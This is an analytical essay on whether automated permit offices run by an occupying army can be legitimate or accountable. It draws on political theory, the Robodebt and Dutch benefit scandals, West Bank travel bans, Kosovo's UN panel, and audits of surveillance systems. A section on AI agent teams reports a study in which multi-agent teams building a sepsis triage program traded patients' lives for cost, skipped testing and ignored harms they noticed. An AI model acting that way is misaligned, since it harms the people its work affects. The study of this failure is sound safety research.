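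By this test, the army's office has authority over some of what it does. If 3,000 workers all arrive at four in the morning to cross a bridge that takes 600 people an hour, the last one waits five hours and the average wait is two and a half. If the software assigns each worker a time, they cross when they would have anyway but can spend the wait in bed. Mira cannot work out the best time herself, because it depends on what the other 2,999 workers do, so she has good reason to keep to her slot even though an army assigned it.

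A security refusal is harder to justify to Mira. She has a reason not to endanger anyone, but she already knows that she is not planning an attack, so obeying the refusal does not help her act on that reason. She might still have reason to accept screening in general, as airline passengers do, if it protects people she cares about. But if the permits exist to limit the number of foreign workers or to keep land clear for settlers, they serve the army's purposes and do not help her act on any reason she has.

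Of these theories, Raz's is the most favourable to automation, because better software will outperform people's own judgement on more questions. But it grants authority one question at a time, so the right to assign bridge slots does not include the right to govern the territory. Raz also excludes matters that people should decide for themselves, even at the risk of deciding badly. If a people's choice of who governs them is one of these matters, no record of good decisions can give the army the right to govern.

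### Whether fair foreigners win acceptance

The American sociologist Michael Hechter asks what makes people accept a foreign ruler, a question about perceived legitimacy. In *Alien Rule*, he argues that they will if the ruler is effective and fair. An effective ruler provides a growing economy and public services that suit the local culture, and a fair one follows just procedures. Hechter (2013), in *Alien Rule and Its Discontents*, defines alien rule broadly as the government of one cultural group by individuals from another, which includes company mergers as well as occupations and colonies.

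An outsider can be more acceptable than a local as an administrator because he takes no side in local quarrels, and people might see software as neutral in the same way. Medieval Genoa hired an outsider, the *podestà*, to govern for a year at a time because its feuding clans did not trust one another, and sent him home when his term ended. In the nineteenth century, the Qing government employed a largely British staff to run China's customs service, though it did so under heavy pressure from foreign powers. The service brought in revenue reliably. Neither case shows good administration replacing consent, and Genoa's arrangement depended on the city's consent.

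Japan's colonies are a better test, because Japan took both Taiwan and Korea without asking the inhabitants. Koreans resisted far more than Taiwanese did. In *Resistance to Alien Rule in Taiwan and Korea*, Hechter (2013) attributes this partly to Japan governing Taiwan more fairly and giving its local elites more to gain from cooperating. However, Koreans may have resisted more because they had lost a state of their own. Korea had been a kingdom for centuries, while Taiwan had belonged to the Qing empire. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

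Hechter (2013), in *Dynamics of Military Occupation*, calls occupation the most extreme form of alien rule and points out that native elites are almost certain to lose their authority. Software adds to that loss if it removes posts where some of them could have kept a little influence. But the wartime French evidence that sharing power reduces resistance is weak, so it is hard to predict how much losing those posts would matter.

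Hechter also helped to run one of the few direct tests. *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* (Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment with American and Israeli students that separated a ruler's foreignness from his other characteristics. The students complied less with alien rulers than with native ones, and giving the alien rulers the power to punish did not close the gap. Hechter's theory predicts that years of good service would close it, but the experiment did not test this. The students had also lost nothing to their rulers, so the gap is presumably much wider for an army that has killed people's relatives.

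### Takers and makers

Some philosophers of colonialism think that administering people without their consent would be objectionable even if every resident were pleased with the service. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, begins with the opposing view, which she calls instrumentalism. In the philosopher Allen Buchanan's version, a state may rule if it credibly protects basic human rights by means that respect them. An instrumentalist can condemn the Congo under King Leopold of Belgium, whose officials took families hostage until the men had collected enough rubber. But by the early twentieth century reformers were campaigning against forced labour without questioning colonial rule itself, and the League of Nations required some colonial powers to submit annual reports to a commission. If the reformers had succeeded completely, an instrumentalist would have had no remaining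 objection to colonial rule.

Stilz thinks the subject peoples would still have had one. People are "takers" of their institutions, who want good services from them, and also "makers", who want to decide together how to live. Mira does very well as a taker of permits but has no part in making the rules.

Giving the governed population equal votes would not necessarily secure its consent, because equal votes do not settle which group should be voting. Stilz imagines that in 2011 France had overthrown the Libyan dictator Muammar Qaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and given every Libyan the same vote as a French citizen. Even if a joint referendum had approved the annexation, with nearly all the yes votes coming from France, most people would still think that Libyans had lost something, because Libya never had a separate say.

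Stilz therefore asks for more than rights and votes. When people pay taxes, obey the law and cooperate with officials, they must also be able to affirm their part in sustaining the state, instead of feeling that an alien power forces them to do it. Irish voters sent members to the British parliament for over a century, and many of them still felt that Britain was ruling them from outside. But on her account people can make an imposed government their own, and her example is Hawaii, where American planters overthrew the queen in 1893 and more than nine in ten voters chose American statehood in the 1950s. That vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ballot did not offer independence and Native Hawaiians were by then a minority.

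Stilz finds a people's authorship in many ordinary acts of cooperation. A perfect permit office might make that authorship less likely, because it requires almost no cooperation. Mira submits a form and gets an answer without ever vouching for a neighbour, arguing with a registrar or sitting on a committee.

Lea Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In her view, colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms, whether in how the rules are made or in what they contain. The imaginary office's rules are equal in content, since everyone faces the same ones, but they were not made on equal terms. Ypi compares improving only the content to a second forced marriage. Parents who married their daughter to a drunken bully regret it and force her to marry a richer and kinder man.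 The second husband is better, but she still had no say. In the same way, Mira can prefer the four-minute office to the four-week one while denying that the army has a right to run either.

Good explanations can remove one source of this wrong. Ypi describes the Treaty of Waitangi, which Britain and Māori chiefs signed in 1840. In the English text the chiefs ceded sovereignty, while the Māori text promised them the full exercise of their chieftainship. Accurate translation might have exposed the difference before anyone signed. But translating the permit rules accurately would not let people refuse them, because the rules are not an offer.

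Ypi and Stilz disagree about what would repair the wrong. Ypi thinks colonial injustice has ended in Martinique and Guadeloupe, whose people are full French citizens represented in parliament. Stilz thinks a persistently alienated group has some claim to new borders even if the state treats it justly and gives it the vote, though the claim is weaker. If the army's government annexed Mira's territory and gave everyone equal votes, both would condemn the annexation. Ypi could later consider the wrong repaired, but Stilz's judgment would depend on whether the residents had come to see the state as theirs.

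*The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism* (Agrawal and Buchanan, 2025) argues that colonialism's basic wrong is the assumption that colonised people, like children or mentally incompetent adults, cannot manage their own affairs. A reply, *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026), objects that Ypi and Stilz were asking what makes colonialism wrong in itself, which is a separate question from which of its wrongs is fundamental. The permit office can be criticised both as wrong in itself and as treating adults as unable to manage their own affairs, because it decides whether they may go to work, even if it explains its decisions politely.

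An instrumentalist can reply that benevolent foreign rule is not wrong if nobody suffers, and that people feel otherwise only because real colonies were brutal. This is hard to refute because history has no clear example of a harmless colony. But suppose a council elected by the residents ran an office identical to the army's, issuing the same permits just as quickly. The army could suspend every permit overnight, as Israel did in October 2023 with the permits of workers it had checked individually. The council could do the same, but its members would have to face the voters. Good results under the army last only as long as the army wants them, and even people who care only about results should count that against army rule.

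### An explanation and its last line

The philosopher John Danaher used the word "algocracy" in 2016 for government by algorithm. He argued that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part and to understand them, and that algorithms threaten both, even when they decide better than people do. The imaginary office meets the demand for understanding because it gives understandable reasons. Danaher was mostly thinking of societies whose citizens already had some say in government. Mira never had a vote, but people could once plead their case with an official in person. The new office ends these meetings, along with the bribes and favouritism they allowed.

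According to Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar uses the term "automatic authorities" for systems that determine what people may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. Lazar argues that whoever runs such a system owes the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether they are governed legitimately. He also distinguishes what power is for, how it is used and who holds it.

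The office uses its power very well, and its purposes may be decent. But a complete refusal notice would also have to cover who holds that power. Besides citing the rule and giving the evidence, it would state that the army wrote the rule and that no resident approved it or can repeal it. Mira could then judge whether the army governs her legitimately, and she would probably conclude that it does not. Explaining decisions more fully therefore makes the army's lack of legitimate authority clearer.

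### What people think of automated officials

Whether people see a power as legitimate is a separate question, and evidence can do more to settle it. Abiri, a legal scholar, argues that good performance does not guarantee perceived legitimacy. Social media companies gave people far more ways to speak and organise, yet still faced a crisis over who had given them the right to set the rules. He distinguishes thin legality, meaning rules that are public, stable and consistently applied, from thick legality, meaning rules that a political community has written for itself.

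Thin legality, meaning legal form without rights guarantees or independent courts, can make power seem more legitimate. Abiri cites experiments by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which it did so among people in China, even for online censorship. Giving people a voice, respect and neutral treatment had a larger effect. An army that published its permit rules and kept to them could therefore expect to gain some acceptance. Abiri warns that the gain is fragile, and that people may come to see the rules as theatre if practice does not match them.

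In 2020 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich compared human and automated decisions directly by giving 572 people descriptions of European Union policymaking by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. People rated policymaking by politicians alone highest for citizens' chance to take part. They saw no difference between politicians alone and the mixed version in the quality of the process or the results, but tended to regard AI as illegitimate when it decided alone, as the imaginary office does.

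In 2023 Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found, using stories about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, that explaining a decision increased trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection, though the effects varied between the stories. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser's 2021 study of traffic enforcement in the United States may be the most relevant to foreign rule. Black Americans were more likely to prefer automated enforcement to police officers when they learned that few of the officers were Black. People who expect unfair treatment from officials unlike themselves may welcome a machine. If that holds under occupation, replacing foreign soldiers with turnstiles could raise acceptance even though the same army writes the rules.

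Neither these experiments nor Horne and colleagues sampled people under foreign occupation, so the results are a weak guide to what Mira's neighbours would think. Survey participants judging a story about a visa can say anything without risk, and their own officials are usually at least compatriots. People under occupation may hate the army and like the app, or distrust the app because it belongs to the army. Somebody would have to ask them, and people who live under a scoring system have good reason to worry about where their answers go. An army's own satisfaction survey would mostly reproduce the silence of Hume's usurped country. Outside researchers who guaranteed anonymity could learn more, especially if the office opened in some districts before others and they also asked whether people wanted the army to leave.

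High usage, like high enrolment, would not prove consent. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, make this point about companies that adopt European data rules worldwide. Meta earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and received a €1.2 billion fine there in 2023, so its compliance is not evidence that it approves of the rules.

### What software can supply

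A well-run office would still be worth having. It would get a sick man to hospital sooner, end the bribes and the pre-dawn queues, and spare people a soldier's bad temper. A record of every decision would also show who had been treated differently. An army that could provide all this but chose a slow, arbitrary office would add a wrong to the one it already commits. On Raz's theory, some of these services have a limited authority.

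The office cannot give the army a right to govern unless that right comes from good results alone. Engin and colleagues call the ability to govern without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency". Better software increases that ability but not the legitimacy. It may also make the army's rule seem more legitimate, which would make the gap between what people accept and what the army has a right to do wider and harder to see.

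Software could help residents authorise their own government, though. Abiri proposes that public bodies use open procedures to adopt the rules that bind an AI system, publish their reasons and revise the rules regularly. He wants this done by institutions that people already recognise as representing them. In Mira's territory that might be an elected town council or the ministry that existed before the war. Software could collect residents' proposals, translate them between dialects and count the votes on the permit rules. If the result bound the army, the residents would be governing that part of their lives, and the office would get its authority from them instead of from its efficiency. If the army could overrule the vote, for example by keeping a checkpoint shut after residents had voted to open it, the vote would be just another well-run service.

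## Who answers for an automated decision

Even a well-run permit office makes mistakes. The office that first refused Mira made one because its database still listed her brother-in-law at her address. She needs someone to explain the refusal and someone to overturn it. The next applicant will fare no better unless the people responsible for the mistake also face consequences.

Bovens calls the person who must explain his conduct the actor, and the body that can question and judge him the forum. A forum can be a journalist as well as a court, and the consequences can be as informal as a ruined reputation. Consulting residents before writing the permit rules does not count as accountability, because accountability applies to what the actor has already done.

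By that definition the soldier at Mira's turnstile is thoroughly accountable, but to his commander. The software records each time he opens the gate for someone with a flag, so an officer can ask him why. The records give Mira no way to question anyone, and they make it riskier for a soldier to let her through.

### From the turnstile to the state

Suppose Mira finds out about the old address and looks for the person to blame. Everyone involved can truthfully say that someone else refused her. The soldier obeyed a red light. His commander approved the rule that any flag means refusal, but never saw her file. The clerks recorded the address while registering households for rations. The developer's engineers raised the score for people with a detained relative because the army had asked them to.

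In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when many people contribute to a decision. The problem can arise without software. In a travel case ruling published by HaMoked, Israeli judges remarked that the authority that decides on travel bans relies on paraphrased briefs from security officials. They said this needed further examination, but the petitioner had already dropped his case.

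Automation spreads the work among more people and leaves each of them knowing less. A registrar who knew that Mira's brother-in-law had moved out and still turned her away would deserve blame. With the software, perhaps nobody who handled her case knew he had moved. The commander is the best candidate for blame, because he could have ordered a check of old addresses before allowing decisions based on flags. But he has broken no criminal law. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and refusing a work permit is not a war crime.

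The developer answers mainly to its customer, though staff, investors and the press can also put pressure on it, as they did on Microsoft before it cut off some of Unit 8200's services. CIVICUS's *AI Accountability in the Context of Genocide and Occupation* quotes Jalal Abukhater of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, who says his organisation does not engage with Israel, so it targets the companies. He also says Palestinians have no court that would listen to a complaint about an AI system. Palestinians do petition Israeli courts, but usually about one person's ban rather than the software behind it.

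The state's responsibility does not weaken in the same way. Under Article 29 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, the power that holds protected persons is responsible for how its agents treat them, whatever the responsibility of any individual. International law also attributes to a state the acts of its officials and of companies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority. These rules generally apply regardless of what any individual knew. If the refusal breached Mira's rights, the state is responsible even if a computer made the decision and everyone involved acted in good faith.

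But for the most part, only other states can invoke this responsibility. Mira cannot take her ruler to the International Court of Justice, and another state can do so only if her ruler has accepted the court's jurisdiction. In Bovens's terms, the actor is clear but Mira has no forum.

### Two failures among voters

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The software divided each person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with the earnings they had reported each fortnight. A woman might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then live on benefits for six months and report everything correctly. The software would still record her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing. The welfare agency would then demand repayment unless she could prove what she had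 actually earned, often with payslips several years old.

In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging had no basis in law. From 2017 members of an administrative tribunal reached the same view in individual cases. The government did not appeal those decisions, which kept them out of public view, and it continued to send notices. It conceded only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought with help from a legal aid office.

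After the opposition won the 2022 election, the new government set up the Royal Commission, which called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The public service commission later found that twelve current and former officials had broken its code of conduct. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million, on top of refunds and an earlier settlement of A$112 million.

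Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. It read the law to mean that a small mistake, such as a missing signature, could cost a family the whole year's benefit, so some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a model ranked applications by risk and counted a foreign nationality against the applicant. The officials who reviewed the high scores received no explanation of them. Early estimates were of about 26,000 affected parents, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

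In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the Council of State, the highest court for benefits cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Pressure for change came instead from Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented one group of families; the national ombudsman, who backed those families in 2017; journalists; and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. A parliamentary committee reported "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the March 2021 election and returned to office.

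In both countries people had chosen the unlawful or merciless rule, and software helped them apply it to far more families than officials could have handled by hand. No single institution corrected the problem in both cases. A court ended Robodebt, while the courts prolonged the Dutch affair. Voters could try another institution when one failed, but it still took them years. The table compares the institutions they could turn to with those available to Palestinians in the West Bank, and to Kosovo's residents while the UN governed them.

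| Institution | Robodebt | Dutch affair | West Bank | Kosovo under the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court that can order a remedy | Forced the end in 2019 | Backed the tax office until 2019 | Israeli courts, often relying on secret evidence | None, because the UN was immune |
| Parliament that can question the ruler | Held inquiries from 2017 | Exposed the affair | Israel's, for which Palestinians there cannot vote | Local assembly without power over the mission |
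| Public inquiry | Royal Commission | Parliamentary committee | Only if Israel sets one up | Only if the UN sets one up |
| Vote that can remove the ruler | Brought in the government that held the inquiry | Returned the same prime minister | No | No |

### Judges who see the file alone

Laith Abu Zeyad, a campaigner for Amnesty International, applied in September 2019 for a permit to accompany his mother to medical treatment in Jerusalem. The Israeli authorities refused the same day, citing "security reasons". Amnesty International's *Israel/OPT* (2021) reports that when his employer challenged his travel ban before a Jerusalem court in May 2020, he could not get a permit to attend the hearing. His lawyer had to leave the room while the authorities presented their evidence, and the judge accepted that Abu Zeyad was a risk. Amnesty calls the allegation unfounded, but nobody outside that room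 can check it. There is no public evidence that software was involved.

An Israeli judge can question the security service and overrule it, a protection that most people living under a foreign army lack. But the judge would have to know what to ask. Mira's file would list a man whom soldiers once detained as living at her address. She could correct that in one sentence, but she never sees the file, and the judge has no reason to doubt it.

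Shawan Jabarin, who runs the human rights group Al-Haq, repeatedly petitioned against a ban on his travelling abroad. The Israeli Supreme Court (2009) said that it had again studied secret material without him, and it quoted its earlier comparison of him to Jekyll and Hyde, part campaigner and part terrorist. Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that he had never had a meaningful chance to answer. That year, after another petition, Israel let him leave for the first time since 2006. The pattern extends to detention, where *Secret Keepers* (Krebs, 2016) reports that the court does not order releases even when it has documented clear procedural flaws.

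Petitions still do some good, mostly before any ruling. In 2009 the army lifted a travel ban on a man who, according to HaMoked's *Abu Salem et al. v. Military Commander of the West Bank* (2009), had refused to inform for the Shin Bet. It had rejected his appeal and changed its decision only after HaMoked petitioned the High Court. HaMoked's *Annual Report 2024* records 26 travel bans overturned that year, and eight farm gates that the army opened for 919 farmers after petitions.

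The same happened on a larger scale with Palestinians who said their neighbours might kill them on suspicion of informing for Israel. They filed 916 petitions for legal status in Israel between 1996 and 2018, and none ended in a final judgment for the petitioner. But judges often forbade deportation while a case was open, so many stayed for months or years. Such settlements help the petitioner but have little effect on the authorities, since no court has found fault with the list or the people who compiled it.

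Most people on the lists never appeal. The New Arab, citing Haaretz, reports that Israel barred 10,594 West Bank Palestinians from travelling abroad for security reasons in 2021. They filed 339 appeals that year with the Civil Administration, which granted 143, or 42% of the appeals and about one for every 74 people barred. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the uncontested bans may be wrong less often. Still, an authority that grants two in five appeals can't have checked very carefully the first time. An anonymous source told Haaretz that bans are often automatic, for instance on relatives of people accused of terrorism.

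Challenging the whole method has been harder. In October 2006 ACRI and two other groups asked the Supreme Court to abolish the classification of Palestinians as "Shin Bet-prohibited". In 2022 HaMoked still counted more than 10,000 people on a Shin Bet list that barred them from going abroad. Since 2018 a law has sent several kinds of West Bank petition to a lower administrative court first, although Lawfare notes that the High Court can still choose to hear them. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, warned that the lower court does not rule on constitutional or international law, and an objection to a whole system would have to start from those bodies of law.

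The High Court does sometimes strike down a general policy. The Jerusalem Post reports that the court ruled against the state's ban on Red Cross visits to Palestinian detainees because the state had offered no coherent legal basis for it, even after repeated extensions. By then the ban had been in force for more than two years.

### Kosovo's panel and its form letters

The Human Rights Advisory Panel in Kosovo could read the UN mission's files, though often only after long delays, and could publish its judgments, but it could not enforce them. None of its cases concerned software.

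The Human Rights Advisory Panel received 527 complaints, mostly from Kosovo Serbs, and issued 335 opinions finding violations. In 233 cases it found that UN police and prosecutors had failed to properly investigate the killing or disappearance of a complainant's close relative. It recommended public apologies and compensation. The Special Representative sent each family a form letter of regret with a space for the victim's name, and explained that a 1998 General Assembly resolution let the UN pay only for material damage or physical harm. By the panel's account, the UN mission never took meaningful action on any recommendation.

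UNMIK's *SRSG’s statement to the press* replied that the recommendations were only advisory, that the mission had to follow UN rules, and that creating the panel demonstrated the UN's commitment to human rights. The rule on damages was real, and the Special Representative did ask the UN to find another way to pay. But the mission also housed about 600 displaced Roma beside a lead smelter, in camps where some remained for more than ten years, and in 2016 the panel found that this had irreversibly harmed the children who grew up there. The rule can't explain why they weren't compensated, because lead poisoning is physical harm. The UN Secretary-General responded with a voluntary trust fund for Roma communities in general, which received one donation, of $10,000, in five years, according to Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *New report from Harvard Law Clinic, Opre Roma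 Kosovo spotlights urgent need*. Eight years after the panel's opinion, Civil Rights Defenders' *The situation of lead-poisoned Roma communities in Mitrovica, Kosovo, must be resolved* reported that the victims had still received no compensation.

The mission also changed the panel's rules while the panel was judging it. When the panel planned a public hearing on the 2007 killing of two demonstrators by UN police, the Special Representative opposed it, and the panel had to cancel. In October 2009 he issued a direction that let the mission raise new objections to a complaint at any stage and barred the panel from accepting new complaints from April 2010 onward. The mission could do this because the panel depended on it for its powers, and any forum that depends in this way on the actor it judges can have its powers removed when it begins to use them.

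The panel's members wrote that they understood the mission's general failures only after reading dozens of similar investigation files. A court hearing one case at a time might not have reached that understanding. For example, fifty outdated addresses would point to a fault in the register, while a single one looks like bad luck.

### When the officials are agents

If an administering power hands permit cases to a team of AI agents, the problem of many hands reappears inside the software, where researchers can measure it by rerunning the same case many times. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers. The task was to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, while catching 95% of cases and keeping the average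 cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% cost $108,000, or $1,080 a patient averaged over all 100, before counting the cost of anyone else.

The agents therefore had to choose between lives and money, and teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. Two weaker models showed almost no gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

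The researchers then had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would let patients die, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, the gap between teams and single agents was 24 points, but it shrank to about 4 once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and found it decades ago in bystanders who each assumed that someone else would help.

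On the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not close it either. A group chat helped some models. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any agent's files, and to have the manager write a safety document for the system before dividing up the work.

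Srinivasan and colleagues, who tested only Claude models, found weaker evidence in their other tasks. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, and another model's team still fell 8 points short with both remedies in place. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead from outside the usual chain of command also helped the model with the clearest gap.

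In a permit office, one agent might fetch Mira's records, a second score them and a third draft the refusal, all correctly. A lead agent with authority to reopen any case could ask whether her brother-in-law still lives there. But the safety document worked by making the agents more cautious, which in a hospital means treating more people. In a permit office run by an army, caution could easily mean refusing more people, because the army writes the document and would probably define safety as preventing attacks. The document would also have to list wrongful refusals as a harm.

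A lead agent would not give Mira a forum either. The army can switch it off but cannot reprimand, demote or prosecute it. Somebody has to face the consequences when the agent is wrong, so the office would also need a named official who answers to a body outside the army for the agent's decisions.

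## Who can inspect the system

An outside body that holds an official accountable for an AI agent's actions needs its own way to find out what the agent did. Otherwise it has to take the official's word. An audit is a systematic inspection of a system against a stated standard by someone other than its user. How much the inspectors can discover depends mostly on what they can see.

In Mira's case, inspectors who saw only outputs would have a refusal notice citing "security grounds". The records would show her brother-in-law's old address, and the code would show that a detained relative adds points and that any flag leads to a refusal. If inspectors could also run the scoring model, they could correct the address, score her again and see whether the flag disappeared. If the score came from a statistical model, only that test could establish that the address had caused the refusal.

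### Who might do it

The table compares the bodies that might inspect an office like this one. Independence here means independence from the administering power.

| Inspector | Legal access | Technical access | Independence | Power to cause change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The power's own inspectors | Whatever the power grants | Potentially everything | Low to moderate | High if the government listens |
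| The power's courts | One case at a time | The person's file, rarely the code | Moderate | Can order a remedy |
| Developer or cloud provider | Set by contract | Its own product and business records, seldom the customer's data | Low, because the customer pays it | Can withdraw its service |
| Data regulator in the provider's country | Can compel the provider | The provider's records, possibly the stored data | High | Can fine or restrict the provider, not the army |
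| Red Cross and protecting powers | Treaty right to visit people | Residents' accounts, with no express right to records or software | High | Mostly private persuasion |
| UN bodies | Usually by invitation | Usually documents and testimony | High for the experts, lower for the states that vote | Recommendations, unless the Security Council acts |
| Journalists and rights groups | None | Leaks, testimony, sometimes code | High, though many campaign for a cause | Publicity, which moves companies more than armies |
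| Residents' own experts | None | Their neighbours' refusals and local knowledge | High | Little, at some personal risk |

The governing power's own inspectors can see the most. Israel's State Comptroller obtained the Shin Bet's figures on Covid tracing and found four breaches of the rules. But that tracing affected Israeli voters, and a government has less reason to appoint a strict inspector on behalf of people who cannot vote. Human Rights Watch reports that China's Ministry of Public Security answers only to the Communist Party and does not have to report its surveillance to any other agency. A few people in China have sued the police for collecting their biometrics, with no clear result.

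A protecting power is a neutral state that looks after one side's interests in a war. Article 143 of the Fourth Geneva Convention lets its delegates go wherever protected persons are and talk to them without witnesses, and gives the Red Cross the same rights. The occupier may refuse only temporarily and for imperative military necessity. Article 55 also lets a protecting power check food and medical supplies in occupied territory. No article mentions files or software, so delegates could ask people at a turnstile what had happened to them but would have to argue for access to the database.

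Warring states have appointed protecting powers only a handful of times since 1949, because both sides have to agree on one. The Red Cross is usually the only body with these rights, and it keeps most of its findings confidential so that governments keep admitting it. Israel still denied it access to Palestinian detainees for more than two years.

UN bodies publish their findings but often cannot enter the places they report on. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, visited Xinjiang in May 2022 on terms she had agreed with China, and said that the visit was not an investigation. Her office relied instead on official documents and interviews with 40 people. In August it published a report concluding that China might have committed crimes against humanity. In October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the report.

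Residents' own experts know things that aren't in any file, such as who has moved house. They also face the greatest risk. In 2014 a Chinese court sentenced Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur economist who criticised government policy, to life in prison. In 2021 Israel designated the Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq a terrorist organisation, an accusation that Al-Haq and the UN human rights office reject.

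### Taking apart the Xinjiang app

Human Rights Watch did not need China's permission to inspect the app that officials in Xinjiang use, because the app's design was publicly available at the time, according to Human Rights Watch's *How Mass Surveillance Works* (2019). It obtained a copy in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it, which means taking it apart to work out what it does. Cure53 worked on a version from November 2017 and recreated dozens of the screens that officials see. For screens it could not recreate, the researchers read the source code.

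Human Rights Watch also had to establish that the Xinjiang app was genuine. It showed the screens to someone who knew the app, who recognised it. The app's digital certificate, which identifies its developer, matched that of another app by Hebei Far East Communication, a company that the military contractor CETC wholly owned when the Xinjiang app was made. Human Rights Watch wrote to the chairmen of both companies and had received no reply when it published.

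The app showed the researchers what officials had to look for, including which types of people to treat as suspicious. The researchers had no username or password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they could not see how many people the platform had flagged or how the central system combined its data. The leaked bulletins that journalists published later that year supplied some of the numbers but not the detailed rules.

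Human Rights Watch asked foreign governments to sanction Chen Quanguo, Xinjiang's party secretary. The United States did so in July 2020, when it already had plenty of other evidence. Human Rights Watch also asked China to shut the platform down and delete its data, but there is no sign that China did either. This kind of inspection may also work only once, because if the next version keeps its rules on the server, anyone who takes the app apart will find little more than a login page.

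### Watching a checkpoint from outside

Amnesty International had no copy of Red Wolf, the facial recognition software at Hebron's turnstiles, and one of its researchers told Kawash (2023), in *‘The system learns to recognize you’*, that they could not examine it up close. They had to work out how it behaved from the soldiers who used it and the people it scanned.

Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) draws on interviews with 21 people in May and June 2022, seven in Hebron and the others in East Jerusalem. Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans, gave the researchers soldiers' testimony, including that of a commander and two officers who had served early that year. In East Jerusalem, the researchers used a 360-degree camera to map surveillance cameras across ten square kilometres. Nadera Shalhoub-Kevorkian, a Palestinian legal scholar who lived in the Old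 City, walked with them. In Hebron they took only some phone photographs because they feared for their staff, but they counted at least 24 cameras on the outside of one checkpoint.

Seven residents can establish what happens to them at a turnstile, especially when soldiers describe the same thing, but not how often the system fails to recognise someone. Nobody outside the army and its suppliers seems to know Red Wolf's error rates or the threshold it uses. Amnesty could not say with certainty who supplied the facial recognition, although it identified cameras from the Chinese company Hikvision and the Dutch company TKH Security.

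The army could object to Amnesty's method. Amnesty decided at the start not to approach Israeli officials because it feared leaks and risks to its researchers. It wrote to the government only on 19 April 2023, thirteen days before publication. It was also campaigning for a worldwide ban on facial recognition used to identify people, so nobody would expect it to report in the system's favour. These are fair reasons to want a second inspection, which the army could allow. The army responded that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*.

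### Microsoft reviews its customer

In May 2025, three months before the Guardian's report on the phone recordings, Microsoft announced the result of a review of the Israeli military's use of its products. After interviewing dozens of employees, reading documents and hiring an outside firm, it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken its terms of service. In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds.

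The second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, followed the Guardian's report. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the review's limits to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The investigators read financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but never opened the military's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to open theirs. They still found evidence that supported parts of the report, including the defence ministry's use of AI services and the amount of storage it used in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off some services based on this evidence. Smith thanked the Guardian, some of whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

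The promise of privacy is generally good, since it also prevents Microsoft from reading a hospital's patient records. But a provider can learn a good deal from its business records without opening a customer's files. The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was keeping about 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, which the newspaper equated to some 200 million hours of audio. If all of that was recorded calls, it would be about 36 hours for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. A provider that asked why a spy agency needed so much storage might have learned the answer years earlier.

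Microsoft could also decide case by case when its own staff did the work. In the weeks after 7 October 2023, it gave Israel emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. It had no such control over storage that a customer rented.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the final report, left the findings unchanged and announced five kinds of follow-up. They include stricter checks before the company signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of how customers' projects have changed, a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously, and a review of how Microsoft manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. These employees may know the most about a secret project but be the least free to tell headquarters about it.

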